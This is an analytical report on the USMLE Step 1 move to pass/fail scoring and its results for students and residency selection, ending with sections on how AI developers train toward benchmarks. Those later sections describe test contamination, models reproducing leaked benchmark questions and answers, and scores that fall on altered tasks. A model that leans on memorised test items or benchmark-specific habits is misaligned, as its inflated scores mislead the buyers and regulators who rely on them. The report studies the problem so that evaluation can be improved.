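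InCUS participants complained that the numeric score "demeans, devalues, or hijacks" the preclinical curriculum. The surveys of skipped classes support the claim that students neglected material that Step 1 didn't test. The claim that the exam kept schools from changing their courses rests mostly on the schools' own testimony.

The official announcement emphasized student wellbeing. *Should USMLE Step 1 be pass/fail* (2019), an essay on the medical blog KevinMD, describes one reason the exam was so stressful. Candidates could retake Step 1 only if they had failed it, so a low pass stayed on their record permanently and was "almost certainly worse" than a fail. Pass/fail reporting removes that problem because every pass now looks the same. But students were also anxious about competing for residency places, and the new policy did not increase the number of places.

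### Group differences

White students score higher on average on the USMLE than any other self-identified racial group, according to the AAMC. Alison Whelan, its chief medical education officer, said that students who come from poorer families or are the first in their family to attend college may not know how to find preparation courses or be able to pay for them.

Cut-offs can turn a modest difference in average scores into a large difference in opportunities. Suppose one group averages 230 and another 220, each with a standard deviation of 20. About 96% of the first group and 90% of the second reach a pass mark of 194. At a cut-off of 240, those shares fall to 31% and 16%, so members of the first group are almost twice as likely to reach it.

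Hiding the scores prevents this, but the overall effect depends on what directors use instead. Wang, Karunungan and colleagues (2021), in *Residency Program Director Perspectives on Changes to US Medical Licensing Examination*, pointed to concerns about racial disparities in written assessments of students' clinical work and in membership of a medical honour society. Ganesh Kumar, Pontell and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Reform and Greater Equity in Applying to Residency*, found that 44% of trainees from underrepresented groups expected pass/fail reporting to reduce socioeconomic disparities in residency applications, compared with 25% of other trainees.

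### The options, and why Step 2 CK kept its score

The InCUS report described three main options. USMLE could report only a pass or a fail, either for Step 1 alone or for every Step. It could report tiers, such as which quarter or fifth of candidates someone scored in. Or it could combine Step 1 and the two parts of Step 2 into a composite score. At the time, Step 2 included Clinical Skills, a pass/fail exam with actors playing patients, which USMLE's owners discontinued in January 2021.

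Tiers would have hidden small differences within each tier and exaggerated them at the boundaries. If the top quarter began at 243, the one-point gap between 242 and 243 would have looked large, and directors could have asked for only the top quarter. A composite score would have drawn on more questions and so probably had less error, but directors could have ranked applicants by it just as easily. Participants also discussed making numeric reporting optional. Applicants with high scores would presumably have disclosed them, and directors would soon have treated a missing score as a sign of a low one.

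The owners made only Step 1 pass/fail and kept a numeric score on Step 2 CK. In a podcast from USMLE (2020), Michael Barone of NBME said that this did not affect how state boards used the results and seemed the best balance of the views the owners had heard. David Johnson of the Federation of State Medical Boards said the owners had assumed that programmes which could not or would not do without an objective measure would "likely turn to Step 2 CK". Johnson considered this more appropriate because Step 2 CK tests clinical knowledge and research at the time suggested it better predicted some measures of physicians' performance.

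Other official statements were more ambitious. Humayun Chaudhry, the federation's president, said the goal was for directors to look at an assortment of measures, rather than substitute one for another (Murphy, *With no USMLE Step 1 scores, challenges and opportunities arise*). In October 2021, USMLE objected to a national committee's recommendation on residency selection because the recommendation supported filtering (USMLE, 2021). Someone can consistently think that Step 2 CK is the better filter and that nobody should filter by one score alone, but a director with 900 applications could easily accept the first idea and ignore the second.

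### Who objected

In a 2020 national survey cited by Ganesh Kumar and colleagues, 61% of residency directors disagreed with the change and 15% thought it would be beneficial. Of the 11,633 students, residents and fellows in their own survey, 36% thought it was a good idea and 44% did not. Students were more favourable (43%) than residents and fellows (31%). Only about 3% of American trainees responded to that survey, so its exact figures are not very reliable.

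The Association of Program Directors in Radiology objected in a formal statement, *The USMLE Step 1 Pass/Fail Reporting Proposal* (Rozenshtein, Mullins and Marx, 2019). It accepted that excessive reliance on Step 1 led schools to teach to the test, made students more anxious and put minorities at a disadvantage. It did not favour using the exam to screen applicants, but it saw no equal or better way to compare them, because school transcripts followed no common standard and grades had become inflated. It also worried that students would lose an incentive to learn as much as possible. This worry is reasonable, since a student who is confident of passing cannot improve the reported result by studying more.

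*The USMLE Step 1 Pass/Fail Reporting Proposal: Another View* (2019), a reply in the same journal, argues that little evidence connected the scores with patient care and that pass/fail reporting was a necessary first step towards reform. Even if that is right, directors would still need a way to choose which of their 900 applicants to interview.

Graduates of foreign medical schools perhaps had the most to lose. They make up about a quarter of American physicians, and many come from schools that residency directors barely know. A high Step 1 score let them show, on the same exam everyone else took, that they knew as much as a student from Harvard. ECFMG, the organisation that certifies these graduates, supported how the owners reached their decision, but called a high-quality assessment "essential" for graduates competing for American residencies.

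Students at osteopathic schools, which award the DO rather than the MD, were in a similar position. They have their own licensing exam and often take the USMLE as well, but the first level of the osteopathic exam also became pass/fail in 2022. Among osteopathic and international students, 61% expected their training background to put them at a disadvantage under pass/fail reporting, compared with 31% of students at American MD schools. Two thirds of the osteopathic and international students and half of the MD students thought they would be unable to distinguish themselves on merit without a Step 1 score.

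If directors could no longer compare scores, they might pay more attention to the name of the school. KevinMD's *The USMLE Step 1 score reporting change looks bad* (2021) quotes LaShyra Nolen, then a first-year student at Harvard Medical School, who warned that the change "could reinforce the hierarchy among med schools". When Wang and colleagues surveyed 866 directors in early 2021, 46% said they would give more weight to a school's prestige, and around two thirds said they would give more weight to reference letters. Letters could favour many of the same students, because those at prestigious schools are more likely to know well-known doctors who can write for them.

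Other critics expected the pressure to move to another exam. Anna Goshua, a Stanford medical student, asked whether the change would "merely kick the stress can down the road". In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 83% of directors said they would put more emphasis on Step 2 CK. Students could then no longer make up for a mediocre Step 1 score with a better one on Step 2 CK, and their only chance at a high score would come later. *The US Residency Selection Process After the United States Medical Licensing Examination* also raises the possibility that preparing for Step 2 CK would harm students' performance in their clinical placements. That would be worse than missing lectures to study for Step 1, because students would lose time with patients.

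### Should the exam change first?

The InCUS report itself warned that changing the USMLE alone would not fix residency selection, and that removing scores in isolation could create more unintended problems for applicants and programmes. One participant advised the exam's owners that the real issue was how people used the score, not that the exam had one.

This is the thinking behind the report's remark that a weight of 10%, or even 25%, might have caused no controversy. Many medical schools already gave subject exams a weight of 15–25% in grading clinical placements. Suppose a director summed up everything else about an applicant in a second score and gave the exam a 25% weight. An applicant one standard deviation ahead on the exam would then only tie with someone a third of a standard deviation ahead on the second score.

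But nobody could make programmes adopt such a weight, and someone would have had to put numbers on the other 75%. In The Sheriff of Sodium's *InCUS* (2019), J. Bryan Carmody argued that doing so would start new competitions. If the formula counted publications, for example, students would have a reason to put their names on a dozen minor papers instead of doing one meaningful project. Carmody also suspected that the organisations behind the conference liked the idea because it would protect their income from practice tests and application fees, though his suspicion was partly based on rumour.

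Carmody and the organisers also disagreed about the order of reform. The organisers wanted changes to the exam to come with wider changes to residency selection. Carmody wanted to make Step 1 pass/fail first, arguing that as long as directors had a convenient number, nobody would be forced to limit applications or improve schools' reports on their students. This argument is strongest if directors have no other score to use. The owners kept the Step 2 CK score, which weakened the pressure for wider reform but also spared applicants and programmes some of the disruption InCUS had warned about.

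### Which reasons apply to AI certification?

Buyers and regulators could misuse small score differences between AI systems in the same way. Suppose two models score 90% and 92% on a certification test of 500 questions. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 percentage points, or somewhat less if both models answer the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. A hospital that chose the second model for its higher score could easily be choosing it because of noise. This problem is easier to fix for AI than for doctors, because a model can answer 10,000 questions without getting tired, which would cut the standard error to about 0.4 points. The difficulty would be writing that many good questions and keeping them secret.

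Adding questions to the test would not help if buyers used the result for a purpose the test was not designed for. A regulator might have good evidence that a system scoring 90% is safe enough to take patients' histories. That evidence would not show that a system scoring 95% takes better histories, but a hospital comparing products would be tempted to assume it does.

Students skipped ethics sessions because they had limited time. AI developers could also neglect untested skills, because they have limited computing power, staff and time before a release. However, a developer with enough resources could work on both tested and untested skills, and the Step 1 experience cannot show how much a model's untested abilities would suffer.

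The argument about wellbeing depends on the candidate being human, because a person has to live with burnout or a permanent low score, whereas a developer can retrain or replace a model. The diversity argument is also about people, since cut-offs excluded individuals who had less money for preparation and so made the medical profession less representative of its patients. Small AI companies might also be unable to afford as much test preparation as large ones, but that is an issue of fair competition between businesses. With AI, differences between groups of patients matter more. If a model gives worse advice to some groups than to others, a single "pass" could hide the problem, so a regulator needs more detailed results.

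The objection about unknown schools applies to AI companies too. A published score would let a little-known developer show that its system was as good as a famous company's. If the test only reported pass or fail, hospitals might choose by reputation.

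## What happened after Step 1 became pass/fail?

Candidates who have passed Step 1 since 26 January 2022 have received no score. The change was a natural experiment, an event that wasn't planned as a study but lets researchers compare people before and after it. The comparison is imperfect because every candidate moved to the new format on the same day, leaving no comparison group that still received scores, and because the pass mark, the mix of candidates and the teaching in medical schools all changed at about the same time.

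### Pass rates

More candidates have failed since the change. USMLE's *Performance Data* gives the percentage who passed each year:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD students, first attempts | 97 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| MD students, all attempts | 96 | 97 | 95 | 91 | 90 | 89 | 91 |
| Osteopathic students, first attempts | 96 | 96 | 94 | 89 | 87 | 86 | 89 |
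| Foreign schools, first attempts | 82 | 87 | 82 | 74 | 72 | 73 | 75 |

Until 2024, USMLE grouped Canadian schools with American ones. In 2025 it moved them to the foreign group, so that year's figures are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

The failure rate among MD students taking the exam for the first time rose from about 4% in 2021 (roughly 900 students) to 9% in 2024 (roughly 2,100), then fell to 7% in 2025. The pass rate for all attempts is lower than for first attempts because it includes people retaking the exam after failing, about 70% of whom pass. Repeat attempts by MD students also rose, from 798 in 2021 to 2,422 in 2024.

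Some papers quote a pass rate without saying whether it covers first attempts or all attempts. For example, *Student-specific Factors Associated with Passing the USMLE Step 1 Examination* (Spier, Yamron and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop from 95% in 2021 to 90% in 2023. Those figures cover all attempts. The first-attempt rate fell from 96% to 92% over the same period. Comparing a first-attempt rate from before the change with an all-attempts rate from after it exaggerates the fall.

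### Why did more candidates fail?

USMLE raised the pass mark from 194 to 196 on the day it stopped reporting Step 1 scores. First-time failures among MD students rose by about 3 percentage points in 2022, and USMLE attributed some of the increase to the higher pass mark. The effect was probably small. If scores were roughly bell-shaped, with the 2021 mean of 231 and a standard deviation of 20, a little under 1% of candidates would have scored 194 or 195, enough to pass under the old standard but not the new one. To cause the whole increase, the pass mark would have had to rise by 5 or 6 points. It also stayed at 196 while the pass rate fell further, to 91%, and then recovered to 93%.

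The pandemic may also have lowered the pass rate. Most students who took Step 1 in 2022 had started medical school in 2020, when much of the teaching moved online. But the pass rate was lowest in 2024, among students who had mostly started in 2022. Some of them had taken undergraduate science courses online, so the pandemic may still have affected their results. Step 2 CK results show little sign of a general decline in knowledge, since the mean score rose from 247 to 250 between 2021–22 and 2024–25. However, students had a stronger reason to study for Step 2 CK, because it still gave them a score.

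Candidates could also choose when to take the exam. Students with excellent practice results had a reason to take Step 1 before the change, while those who expected a low pass had a reason to wait. USMLE noticed unusual timing around the transition date and warned that test-takers then might not be typical. These choices would have lowered the pass rate in early 2022, but the effect should have faded once the students who waited had taken the exam.

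The change in who took the exam seems to have lasted among graduates of foreign schools. The number of first-time candidates from these schools rose by 30%, from 16,952 in 2021 to 22,030 in 2022, and stayed near that level through 2025, by which time a temporary backlog would have cleared. Pass/fail reporting may have attracted people who would previously not have taken the exam because a low score would have ruined their chances of a residency. The number of first-time MD candidates hardly changed, so a change in who took the exam cannot explain much of the fall in the MD pass rate.

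The exam apparently did not get harder. USMLE said that it had not changed the test's specifications or the targeted difficulty of the questions, and it adjusts scores statistically so that candidates who receive a harder set of questions face the same standard. Students may instead have prepared differently once they needed only a pass.

### Effort after a readiness test

The most detailed evidence on preparation comes from Denton and Gray (2026), in *Change in Medical Student Preparation for USMLE Step 1 after the Transition*. They studied 449 students in a joint programme of Ochsner Health and the University of Queensland. Students spend two years in Brisbane and then two in New Orleans, and they take a Step 1 preparation course from July to November of the second year. To pass the course, they must score the equivalent of a Step 1 pass on an NBME practice exam in early November. They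 then study independently and take Step 1 in late December or early January.

The school pays for a commercial question bank, so Denton and Gray could count the questions students answered each month instead of relying on their memories. These are the averages for students who passed the readiness test, together with the Step 1 results for everyone in the study:

| | 2019–2021 | 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
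| Questions, July to October | 2,031 | 2,553 |
| Questions, November | 737 | 630 |
| Questions, December | 965 | 458 |
| Total questions | 3,733 | 3,641 |
| Passed Step 1 first time | 248 of 256 (97%) | 179 of 193 (93%) |

The later students answered 26% more questions than the earlier ones before the readiness test, but 36% fewer in November and December, the months during and after the test. The 36% is the difference between the two groups over both months, as Denton and Gray's table shows, although their text describes it as a fall from November to December. Most of the difference arose in December, when the later students answered less than half as many questions as the earlier ones.

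So the students did about as much work as before, but more of it earlier. When Step 1 had a score, a student who passed the readiness test still had good reason to keep studying, because each further point might help with residency. After the change, a student with the same result knew they would probably pass and had no higher score to work for. Denton and Gray suggest that some students became overconfident, and that students may also have been tired after working hard to pass the readiness test.

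The evidence that students eased off after the readiness test is much stronger than the evidence that easing off caused more of them to fail. Of the 193 later students, 14 failed, about eight more than would have failed at the earlier rate. The study compares monthly averages and does not show whether the students who failed had stopped practising. The later students also faced the higher pass mark, which Denton and Gray consider the main explanation for the national decline.

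### Did students learn less?

*Comparison of Medical students' preparation for the United States Medical Licensing Examination* (Prasad, Perez and Carnevale, 2025) examined four classes of about 50 students at Nova Southeastern University in Florida. The 2020 and 2021 classes took Step 1 with scores, and the 2022 and 2023 classes took it pass/fail. In the weeks set aside for Step 1, the pass/fail classes reported studying for fewer weeks and fewer hours a day. Most of them reported 6 to 10 hours a day, while more of the earlier students reported over 10.

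Average results on practice exams did not change significantly. The lowest scores were 5 to 10 percentage points lower in the pass/fail classes, but one or two struggling students can determine the lowest score in a class of 50. First-time pass rates on Step 1 were 100%, 98%, 98% and 96%, where one student accounts for a difference of 2 points. Students continued to rely on commercial materials. The same question bank remained the most popular resource, although flashcards became more popular relative to video lectures.

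A practice exam taken during preparation cannot show how much students knew by the end of it. For that, the best evidence comes from the osteopathic exam, whose first level became pass/fail in May 2022. Its owner kept calculating the numeric scores without reporting them, and *Effect of COMLEX-USA Level 1 pass/fail score reporting on student stress* (2026) compares those hidden scores with the last reported ones. The figures below are in standard deviations from the average of all three years:

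| | 2021–22 (scored) | 2022–23 (pass/fail) | 2023–24 (pass/fail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.23 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Standard deviation | 1.13 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Highest score | 4.42 | 4.13 | 3.83 |
| First-time pass rate | 92.2% | 90.6% | 93.0% |

The average score fell after the change, but by the second year slightly more students passed. This was possible because scores bunched closer together, with fewer students far above the pass mark. If scores were roughly bell-shaped, about 16% of students in 2021–22 scored at least one standard deviation above that year's mean, and only about 4% reached the same level two years later. People who need only a pass have little reason to aim much higher, and the same could be true of AI developers.

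The scores cannot show how much useful knowledge the students lost. Some of the lost points may have reflected an understanding of disease that would have helped on the wards, and others only familiarity with the exam. The pandemic could have lowered the average here too, although it is harder to see why it would have affected the top scores so strongly. The recovery in the pass rate did not last. According to Campbell University's *COMLEX-USA Level 1*, the national first-time pass rate was about 90% in both 2024–25 and 2025–26.

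When the exam's owner asked the 2023–24 candidates how pass/fail reporting had affected their preparation time, 75% said it had made no difference, 16% said they had prepared more and 10% said less. Those who had prepared less had the highest scores, which suggests that the strongest students were the most likely to cut back. But these students had never prepared for a scored version, so they could only guess how long they would have spent on one. The fall in scores suggests that preparation changed more than they realised.

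### Stress

In the same survey, 60% of osteopathic students agreed that pass/fail reporting had reduced their stress, 25% were neutral and 15% disagreed. Of the 9,222 first-time candidates, 7,309 responded. However, the survey relied on the imagined comparison, and the researchers were employees or consultants of the exam's owner. Twardowski and colleagues compared successive classes at one osteopathic college and found no reduction in stress. Their students all had to take Step 1 as well as the osteopathic exam.

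A before-and-after comparison at Georgetown University by Baniadam and colleagues helps explain the mixed results. During most of their second year, students preparing for the pass/fail exam were less stressed about Step 1 than those who had prepared for the scored exam. The difference disappeared in the final weeks, when both groups were studying full time. According to the description of the study in *Impact of USMLE Step 1 transition to pass/fail scoring system* (Al Doori, Zaki and Joshi, 2024), the pass/fail students were more stressed about Step 2, course grades and clinical placements.

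Al Doori and colleagues surveyed 102 students at Drexel University who had taken the pass/fail exam. Although 97% had passed, 74% had slept poorly in the run-up to it, and 66% thought they had put more into their education than was reasonable for their health. Pass/fail exams can therefore still be stressful, but without comparable figures for students who took the scored exam, we can't tell whether stress fell.

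In 2024, Spier and colleagues surveyed students at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, who had six weeks to prepare for Step 1 and pass it. Of the 93 who replied, 27 missed that deadline. Three of them had failed the exam, and the others had postponed it. The most common reason, which 14 of the 27 gave, was burnout or poor mental health. Another 13 had reached the passing range on practice exams but did not feel comfortable with their scores.

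Their caution is understandable, because failing Step 1 can still hurt an applicant's chances of getting a residency. Al Doori and colleagues cite a survey in which a third of residency directors said they would never consider an applicant who had failed it on the first attempt. *Some specialties matched only residents who passed license exams on first try*, an American Medical Association article, reports that in some specialties every new resident had passed the licensing exams the first time. Removing the score removed most of the risk for students who were likely to pass comfortably, but much less of it for students near the pass mark.

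### The shift to Step 2 CK

Residency directors gave more attention to Step 2 CK, as 83% of them had predicted. In the last survey before the change (NRMP, 2021), 79% considered the Step 2 CK score when choosing whom to interview, compared with 86% for the Step 1 score. NRMP's *Charting Outcomes* (2024) lists a Step 1 pass, the school's summary letter and letters from specialists as the main considerations. In *Charting Outcomes* (2026), the Step 2 CK score had become the most cited factor, at 89%, just ahead of a Step 1 pass at 87% and letters from specialists at 86%. The response rate fell from 23% in 2021 to 18% in 2024 and 13% in 2026, so the exact order means little, but the 10-point rise for Step 2 CK since 2021 fits the directors' prediction.

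Strict Step 2 CK cut-offs do not seem to have become as common as Step 1 cut-offs were. In 2021, 38% of programmes required MD applicants to reach a target score on Step 1, and 27% required one on Step 2 CK. The Step 2 CK figure was 30% in 2024, according to AMA's *After Step 1 scoring change, what residency programs look for now*. In 2026, 76% of programmes required MD applicants to have taken Step 2 CK before an interview, and 26% of those set a target score, or about 20% of all programmes. NRMP had reworded the question and advises caution in comparing the years. Directors can also sort applicants by score without setting a target.

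Step 2 CK may give residency directors better information than Step 1 did, as the exams' owners had argued. But students now have only one numeric score, as critics had feared, and a student who does badly on it has little time to show anything else before applications are due.

The main recent change to the USMLE itself also concerns Step 2 CK, whose pass mark rose to 218 in July 2025. In a partial report for 2025–26, which NBME prepared for the University of Colorado, the national first-time pass rate was 96%, down from 98% the year before, and the mean score was 245, down from 250. It is too early to say that scores have started to fall, because students who take the exam at different times of year may differ in ability, and the national group no longer includes Canadian schools.

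### Research, reputation and applications

Applicants also did more research, or at least listed more of it. *Escalating Research Output After the USMLE Step 1 Pass/Fail Transition* (Al-Marrawi, Burmeister and colleagues, 2026) uses NRMP reports to count the publications, abstracts and presentations that orthopaedic surgery applicants from American MD schools listed. Those who got a place averaged 6.7 items in 2014 and 23.8 in 2024. Unsuccessful applicants also listed more each year, but in 2024 the successful ones listed 32% more than they did.

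The count was already growing by about 1.3 items a year from 2014 to 2020, before Step 1 changed. Al-Marrawi and colleagues report growth of 5.2 items a year between 2022 and 2024, but they also report a 44% rise over those two years, which implies about 3.7 a year. Either figure is well above the earlier trend. The timing also fits the reform, because the class of 2024 was the first to apply without numeric Step 1 scores. However, the later estimate depends on only two reports, and orthopaedics is among the most competitive specialties. *Publication Volume and Equity in Competitive Surgical Residency Programs* notes that research counts had been rising for a decade, most sharply in surgical fields, so the reform probably sped up an existing competition.

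Most of these items are probably not substantial research, since few students could complete 24 serious projects while training as doctors. Applicants report the totals themselves, and a poster adds as much to the total as a major paper. Al-Marrawi and colleagues worry about people accepting authorship for minimal work, much as J. Bryan Carmody predicted when he argued against putting publications into a selection formula. The AAMC's planned application form for 2027 asks applicants to identify their three most meaningful works and show where they were first author. This should help directors who read the form, but those who want a quick number may still count the items.

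The evidence on school reputation is weaker. Before the change, 38% of directors considered it when choosing whom to interview, and 46% expected to give it more weight afterward. *Does Medical School Prestige Impact Match Rates in Competitive Specialties?* (Cuttica, Keith and colleagues, 2025) compared the 20 highest-ranked and 20 lowest-ranked MD schools in the 2024 match. The top schools placed 12.2% of their students in five competitive specialties, and the bottom schools 8.4%.

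When Cuttica and colleagues included only schools with their own residency programme in the specialty, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that having such a programme may matter more than prestige. But the figures were still 12.1% and 9.1%, and a real difference is harder to detect with fewer schools. The study has no data from before 2022, but earlier studies had already found similar advantages for prestigious schools in dermatology, neurosurgery and otolaryngology, so there is no good evidence that the reform increased them.

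The reform also did little to reduce the number of applications, which had made a quick filter attractive. In 2021 the average programme received 1,013 applications for 9 positions and rejected half of the applications with a standardised screen. Applicants could still gain a small advantage by applying to more programmes. Many specialties have since introduced preference signals, which let applicants show special interest in a limited number of programmes. If students now send fewer applications, the signals are at least as likely a cause as the loss of the Step 1 score.

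### Did the reform meet its aims?

One important hope was that students would return to subjects Step 1 did not test, such as ethics and health policy. Researchers do not appear to have repeated the Nebraska survey of skipped classes with students who took the pass/fail exam. The closest evidence is a survey of 67 University of South Dakota students by Derby, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies for Success*. Of those who answered the relevant question, 82% said trying to get good grades had at least moderately reduced their motivation to study for Step 1. This suggests coursework could compete with the exam for their attention, but nobody asked the same question when Step 1 was scored.

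In written comments, however, 19 of the South Dakota students asked for more exam-style questions in the school's own quizzes or for teaching that followed Step 1 more closely. They still had to pass the exam, and they wanted the school's help. Derby and colleagues also cite a finding that 62% of medical schools expected to shorten their preclinical courses from two years to 18 months, and that about a fifth of those schools said the Step 1 change had influenced them. A shorter course could leave less room for untested subjects, unless schools cut the tested material instead.

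Researchers know similarly little about how the change affected students' clinical work. In *Family Medicine Clerkship Directors' Perspectives on USMLE Pass/Fail Scoring* (2024), 84% of the people who run family medicine placements had not compared students' standardised exam results from before and after the change. The effect on differences between groups of applicants is also hard to judge. Hiding Step 1 scores removed one barrier, but competition for publications favours students whose schools have research funding and well-connected mentors.

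On this evidence, the aims fared as follows:

| Aim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop directors ranking applicants by Step 1 score | Met | New candidates who pass have no score to report |
| Make preclinical study less stressful | Met before the final weeks, on limited evidence | Georgetown students were less stressed until full-time study began |
| Improve wellbeing across medical school | Unknown | Some of the stress moved to Step 2 CK, grades and placements |
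| Return students' attention to untested subjects | Unknown | No before-and-after measurement |
| Have directors weigh a range of evidence instead of substituting another score | Unmet | Step 2 CK became the most cited factor |
| Reduce unequal access to residency | Unknown | No study separates the reform's effect from other changes |

The "unmet" verdict is the most debatable, because directors cite letters almost as often as Step 2 CK, and fewer of them seem to use a strict cut-off than before. But they were already considering letters in 2021, and they responded to losing Step 1 scores mainly by paying more attention to Step 2 CK scores.

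## How do AI developers train toward tests that matter to them?

When Step 1 became pass/fail, students put more effort into the results residency directors could still see. AI developers also work towards the results their customers see, and have more ways to do so than students do. They can train a model on tasks in a test's format, reward it for solving similar tasks, choose among versions by their test scores, or privately test many versions and publish only the best result. Test questions can also end up in a model's training data by accident.

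### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data contains questions or answers from a test. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text and many benchmarks are online. Similarly, a medical student whose revision notes happened to include live exam questions would score higher on those questions but learn little that would help with a different patient.

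In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had published in 2024. Each of the 500 problems describes a fault in a real open-source program, which a model must repair, and hidden tests check the repair. The original repairs are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the task for at least some of them. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the problem's identification number.

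Faulty tests made this knowledge more useful. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a specific function name that the instructions didn't mention. A model that had seen the original fix would have a large advantage on that problem, even over a model that was better at programming. OpenAI compared training on the solutions to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. It did not estimate how many points the leaks had added to the best score, which was then 80.9%.

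OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew that advice too, this time because of faulty tasks rather than leaks. Pass rates on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, has also replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its indices, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. It now uses DeepSWE, which Epoch AI, a research group, describes as 113 tasks written from scratch to limit contamination.

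Developers drop benchmarks for other reasons as well. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) links such omissions to the best models now scoring too close to the maximum for these tests to tell them apart. It also warns that a developer may leave out a score because of cost or marketing.

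The most direct recent evidence of contamination comes from base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave four of them a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some wrote out the next questions in the test, in order, with the correct answers. Two reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if a model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

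| Base model | Leaked share of HumanEval (coding) | Leaked share of GSM8K (school mathematics) | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96% | 80% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 74% | 4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 7% | 5% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 9% | 1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

When the leaked questions are marked wrong, Baidu's model falls from first place to last. But the leaks probably added less than 16.6 points to its average, because it might have answered many of those questions correctly anyway. On GSM8K, its score falls from 91 to 17, yet the figures imply that it got about 92% of the leaked questions right and 86% of the others. The true effect could be larger than that six-point difference, because some of the other questions may also have leaked undetected.

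A better measure of score inflation is an audit test like the ones Daniel Koretz used in American schools. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports the results of one for GSM8K, using a new set of similar questions, GSM1k, that no model could have seen. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and those that could more readily reproduce GSM8K questions tended to lose more. The strongest models of the time showed little or no loss. Even the model families with the largest losses could solve many unfamiliar problems, so most of their ability was real.

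A more recent comparison also found no clear inflation. Only models released after the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, could have trained on its questions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) tests whether these models did better on it than their MATH-500 scores would predict. Across 90 models, the later ones did slightly better, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The method could miss a modest effect, and it cannot detect inflation in MATH-500 itself, which is older than all the models. Contamination therefore seems to vary a great deal between developers and between tests.

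### Practice in the test's format

A developer can prepare a model for a test without training it on any of the test's actual questions. For a multiple-choice exam, it can train the model on other multiple-choice questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task" and says it is not malpractice. Medical students do something similar when they use a question bank to learn how exam questions usually work.

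They measured its effect on 56 base models released up to 2024. Among models pretrained with the same amount of computing, those trained after November 2023 scored 7.3 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K, so the newer models appeared to use computing power much better. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. When they tested the models again, the newer models' lead had shrunk to 0.5 points on both tests.

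Older models had gained far more from the practice, which suggests that many newer ones had already received similar practice. Technical reports from the time support this. Some developers had added question-and-answer material to pretraining, and others had rewritten ordinary text to look more like test tasks.

A second experiment makes it less likely that newer models did better because they had memorised the questions. The usual scoring method for two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, checks which answer a model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer and older models did about equally well under that method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead listed the possible answers and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models did much better than the older ones. The questions were the same, so the newer models' advantage came mainly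 from handling the format better.

This practice probably affected ability differently on the two tests. The multiple-choice practice was tiny compared with pretraining, yet it took some older models from the level of guessing to well above it. It could hardly have taught them that much science and history, so they must already have had most of the knowledge but been unable to use it to answer the questions. The practice therefore made their scores a more accurate measure of that knowledge. The mathematics practice was larger and could have taught the models new ways to solve problems. On both tests, comparing a model that had practised with one that had not would have been misleading, so the researchers recommend giving every model the same practice before comparing them.

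### Reinforcement learning on similar tasks

In reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, a developer rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks to make similar attempts more likely. A student gets similar feedback from a question bank that marks each answer immediately, but can work through far fewer tasks.

Training on a wide range of realistic tasks should make a model better at real work. The more those tasks resemble a particular benchmark, the greater the risk that the model learns habits that succeed only on that benchmark. Developers can check their training tasks for copied questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks for agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The check looks for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning,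 but a task can pass it and still be very good practice for a benchmark.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company said it had used substantially more reinforcement learning than for its previous model, Kimi K3, across hundreds of kinds of task. Qin and colleagues tested the new model on 89 DeepSWE tasks and on altered versions of those tasks, which came from Gavin Lo and Justin Lo's benchmark MaxxBench. The alterations change a task's requirements or starting code, for example by requiring lowercase file names. Kimi K3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%.

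These drops suggest that some of the models' success depended on familiarity with the original tasks, even though DeepSWE's designers had written them to limit contamination. But the altered tasks may also be harder, and there is no comparison with a model known to be unfamiliar with the originals. Both models still completed more than 60% of the altered tasks, so they had learned skills that carried over.

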